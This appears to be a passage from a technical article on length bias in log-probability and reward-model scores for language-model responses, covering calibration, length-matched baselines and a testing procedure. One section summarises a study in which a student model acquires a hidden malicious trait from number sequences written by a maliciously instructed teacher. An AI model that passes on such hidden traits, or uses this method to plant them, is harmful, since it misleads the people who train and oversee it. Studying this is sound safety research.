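The next table gives the accuracy Li and colleagues measured with NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right product appears near the top of five recommendations. The values are low because the catalogues contain thousands of products. The full method also changes the model's attention so long titles in a customer's history don't get extra influence.

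| Data | Original recommender | New score only | New score and attention change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 0.0123 | 0.0192 | 0.0195 |
| Office products | 0.0105 | 0.0218 | 0.0224 |
| Books | 0.0062 | 0.0093 | 0.0098 |

Most of the gain comes from the new score, which roughly doubled accuracy on office products. It also spread recommendations most evenly across the five length groups.

The formula isn't neutral, though. It is a weighted mean of token log-probabilities, not the average log-likelihood per bit that Li and colleagues describe. If a model that guesses evenly among the valid tokens reaches one title through a single choice among 1,024 tokens and another through ten choices between two tokens, both titles have a probability of 1 in 1,024. But the weighted score is −6.93 for the first title and −0.69 for the second. Dividing the summed log-probabilities by the total number of bits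 would give −0.69 for both.

For chat answers, the formula reduces to the ordinary averaged score, because every position allows the whole vocabulary and so all the weights are equal. The method could be useful in multiple-choice tests, where the answer options form a small set.

### Subtracting the unprompted probability

Another correction asks how much the prompt raises the probability of the response:

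$$\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is an empty or neutral prompt. This is the subtraction that lm-evaluation-harness offers for multiple-choice questions. It helps most against generic answers, which are probable after almost any prompt. Take the earlier choice between "I don't know." and one version of a 200-token explanation, with made-up unprompted values:

| | With the prompt | Without the prompt | Difference |
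|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | −4.6 | −6.6 | 2.0 |
| Explanation | −45.8 | −130.0 | 84.2 |

The summed score is higher for "I don't know.", while the difference is 82 higher for the explanation. As with a reference model, the subtraction removes most of the length penalty.

This score still needs only one model, so it is reference-free by the definition used here, but the model run without its prompt takes the place of the reference model in a log-ratio. This helps anyone who can't get the starting checkpoint, though it requires a second pass through the model.

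The difference between a response's log-probability with and without the prompt is also a log-ratio, so it tends to grow with length when the model wrote the response. It also measures relevance to the prompt, which isn't the same as quality. A 20-token response that repeats the question might have a log-probability of −2 with the prompt and −50 without it, which gives it a difference of 48 even though it doesn't answer the question.

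Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used a closely related score and tested whether dividing it by length mattered. They studied how a model can pick up a hidden preference from harmless-looking data. A teacher model instructed to love owls or to behave maliciously writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on them can acquire the same trait. To find the sequences that carry the trait most strongly, they scored each one by its log-probability under the biased instruction minus its average log-probability under several neutral ones.

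For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the raw and length-normalized gaps ranked the sequences almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.987 for owls and 0.952 for malicious behaviour. Training on the 10,000 malicious-teacher sequences with the highest normalized gaps led to 36.4% malicious responses, compared with 35.6% for those with the highest raw gaps and 31.3% for random sequences.

The raw and normalized rankings probably agree here because the subtraction had already removed how improbable the sequences are under any instruction, and because the sequences seem to have been similar in length, with a random selection averaging 39 tokens. Neither condition holds for plain log-probabilities of chat answers. Even here, the top 10,000 malicious sequences averaged 42 tokens when ranked by the raw gap and 36 when ranked by the normalized one. Two measures can therefore differ in their top scorers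 despite a high rank correlation over the whole dataset, which matters when one keeps only the best responses.

### Subtracting the expected reward at each length

Another correction measures the length effect in a set of scores and then removes it. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) treat a reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the expected reward at each length and subtract it from the scores.

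Suppose a 400-character response gets a reward of 2.0 and a 1,600-character response gets 2.6. If other responses of about 400 characters average 1.5 and those of about 1,600 average 2.8, the calibrated rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, so the shorter response now has the higher reward. The main version estimates these averages with locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the rewards, giving more weight to responses of similar length and less to outliers. This needs no preference labels or further training, and calibrating 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

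The method rests on three assumptions:

- True quality doesn't depend on length, so between responses of any two lengths the average difference in true reward is zero.
- The data contain enough responses around every length.
- The bias changes gradually with length.

On RewardBench, calibration raised the average score of 33 classifier reward models by 2.93 points. The gain was 3.11 points when Huang and colleagues first applied a fixed penalty per character. A few models lost up to about a point of accuracy. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

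They also used calibrated rewards to label preference pairs for DPO training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one of the reward models, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 41.0% to 50.5% and shortened the average answer from 2,438 to 1,858 characters.

RewardBench probably overstates how well the method works, because Huang and colleagues report that always picking the shorter response is right on 60% of its pairs. Quality does depend on length there, so any correction that moves verdicts towards shorter responses has an advantage. The best average accuracy came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length effect, which makes a reward model favour short responses. The DPO results are better evidence because the win rate used there adjusts for length separately.

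Always picking the shorter response is right 90% of the time on RewardBench's Chat Hard section. Plain sums of log-probabilities favor shorter responses, so they should have done well there, but the benchmark's reference-free results were mostly below chance. This supports the earlier inference that those results didn't come from plain sums.

Huang and colleagues did not test calibration on reference-free log-probabilities. Their closest test used 46 DPO models scored by their log-ratios, where the average gain was 1.60 points, or 1.68 with the penalty. A simpler version of calibration, which averages all rewards within a fixed distance in length, lowered Qwen1.5-72B-Chat's score from 71.5 to 49.9. They consider the DPO results noisier because some reference models were unavailable.

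The method seems well suited to summed log-probabilities. If the expected sum for a response of $n$ tokens is $a + bn$, the regression can estimate it from data and subtract it, with no exponent to choose. However, this corrects only the average at each length, not the spread. If token log-probabilities vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, their sum has a standard deviation of 5 over 100 tokens and about 16 over 1,000. After calibration, scores at both lengths average zero, but the best and worst scores among many candidates will probably both belong to long responses. Dividing by the typical spread at each length would fix this, but that spread would also have to be estimated.

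### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

Calibration assumes that longer responses are no better on average, which is false for some prompts. A proof or a travel plan may need several hundred words, and an answer that leaves out half of the steps is worse. Removing all correlation between reward and length would therefore remove some of the credit for completeness.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality that a judge sees in a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length.

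They tested this by having GPT-4 answer under different instructions and then compare the results with its ordinary answers. Repeating the same answer three times made it much longer without adding information, and it won less than half of the comparisons. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for a concise one lowered it to 16.0%. The judge therefore seems to prefer long answers largely because they contain more content. More content isn't enough on its own, since answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost.

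Neither the summed nor the averaged log-probability score rewards a response for covering more material. In information theory, the information in a message is its negative log-probability. The summed score therefore ranks the response with the least information highest, and the averaged score does the same for information per token. This comparison is only loose, because information in this sense also includes useless surprises such as random letters, and because Hu and colleagues use a different entropy measure.

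Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to compare models without giving longer answers an advantage. It has five GPT-4 baseline answers to each AlpacaEval question, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. A model's answer is compared with the baseline from the same band. The table shows win rates (%) for GPT-4 under three instructions. The last instruction, which they call "Quality Enhancement", asks for detail, relevance and logic together.

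| Instruction | People, usual baseline | GPT-4 judge, usual baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched baseline | GPT-4 judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

When answers were matched in length, GPT-4's win rates were within about a point of people's. Hu and colleagues also see the large gaps between the length-controlled win rate and people's verdicts as a flaw in that measure. This is a little unfair, because the measure estimates verdicts at equal lengths, and people judged answers of unequal length. The people in this study disliked the concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, so a preference for longer answers isn't limited to language models.

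Length matching also helps show how much of DPO's benefit comes from longer answers. DPO lengthened the Tulu 2 models' answers by about 80 words. The models' win rates rose by 4.7 points (7B), 6.5 points (13B) and 8.3 points (70B) against the usual baseline, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against length-matched baselines. On this measure, roughly two thirds to five sixths of the improvement remained.

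The bands are wide, so a 10-word answer can still be compared with one of 190 words. Hu and colleagues also warn that forcing an answer to a given length may change its quality, and that GPT-4 serves as both baseline and judge.

### Corrections that go too far

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that efforts to remove a preference for long answers can create a preference for short ones. They tested five classifier reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (about 184 words), a correct answer (about 171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the shorter or the wordier version.

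An older reward model based on DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models were trained on data chosen to discourage a preference for length. They did worse when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. This test is more convincing than a correlation with length because it holds correctness fixed.

Fein and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration in best-of-64 selection, where a reward model picks one of 64 responses to the same prompt. When they pooled all responses to AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within each prompt, however, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23.

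On mathematics problems, calibration lowered the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 61.2%. Most of the drop came from one model, whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Calibrating on responses pooled across prompts can create a length bias. Suppose one prompt has two responses of 100 and 200 tokens, both with a reward of 1, and another has two of 500 and 600 tokens, both with a reward of 3. Length makes no difference to the reward within either prompt. But a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.47 per 100 tokens, so calibration subtracts 0.47 more from the longer response to each prompt and creates a bias toward the shorter one.

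This problem should be worse for log-probability scores. Like DPO log-ratios, plain log-probabilities aren't comparable across prompts, because they depend heavily on how predictable the topic is. It would be safer to fit the difference between two scores for the same prompt to the difference in length, which cancels anything that depends only on the prompt. Huang and colleagues do this when they calibrate GPT-4's pairwise verdicts.

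Fein and colleagues find the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates wordy from concise correct answers, and remove it. This reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval, and average accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 62.8%. The method changes the single internal state from which a classifier computes its reward. A log-probability score depends on the states at every token, so the method would need changes to work with such a score.

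### How to test a score for length bias

Anyone with a few hundred labelled preference pairs can check a log-probability score before relying on it:

1. Compute the summed and the averaged score from the same token log-probabilities, and report the accuracy of both.
2. Report the accuracy of always picking the shorter response and of always picking the longer one.
3. Report accuracy separately for pairs with a longer chosen response and pairs with a shorter one, then for small, medium and large differences in length.
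4. Repeat the test on pairs whose lengths are within about 10% of each other.
5. Choose any exponent or calibration on other data, then run all the steps again.

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the chosen response is longer in 700 and shorter in 300. These made-up accuracies (%) show what the breakdown can reveal:

| Score | Chosen is longer | Chosen is shorter | All pairs | Mean of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
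| Always the longer response | 100 | 0 | 70.0 | 50 |
| Summed | 40 | 90 | 55.0 | 65 |
| Averaged | 85 | 35 | 70.0 | 60 |
| Corrected | 68 | 66 | 67.4 | 67 |

The averaged score looks best on all pairs, but it is only as accurate as a rule that ignores the text. The corrected score has lower overall accuracy, but it is the only one that does about equally well in both groups. It would be the safest choice for data with a different mix of lengths. If future data has the same mix and its longer answers really are better, the corrected score's lower overall accuracy is a real disadvantage.

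Length-matched pairs come closest to showing what the score captures apart from length. The two responses in each pair need to have similar lengths, whereas RewardBench's AlpacaEval Length subset matches only the average lengths. Matched pairs may be unusual in other ways, and there may be few of them. With 100 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

If a score will be used to pick the best of many responses, evaluators can also compute its correlation with length within each prompt and compare the average length of the selected responses with that of all candidates. They can also test the score by editing existing answers. A good answer pasted twice shouldn't score higher than the original, and a correct answer rewritten at greater length without adding errors should still outscore a wrong one about as often as before.
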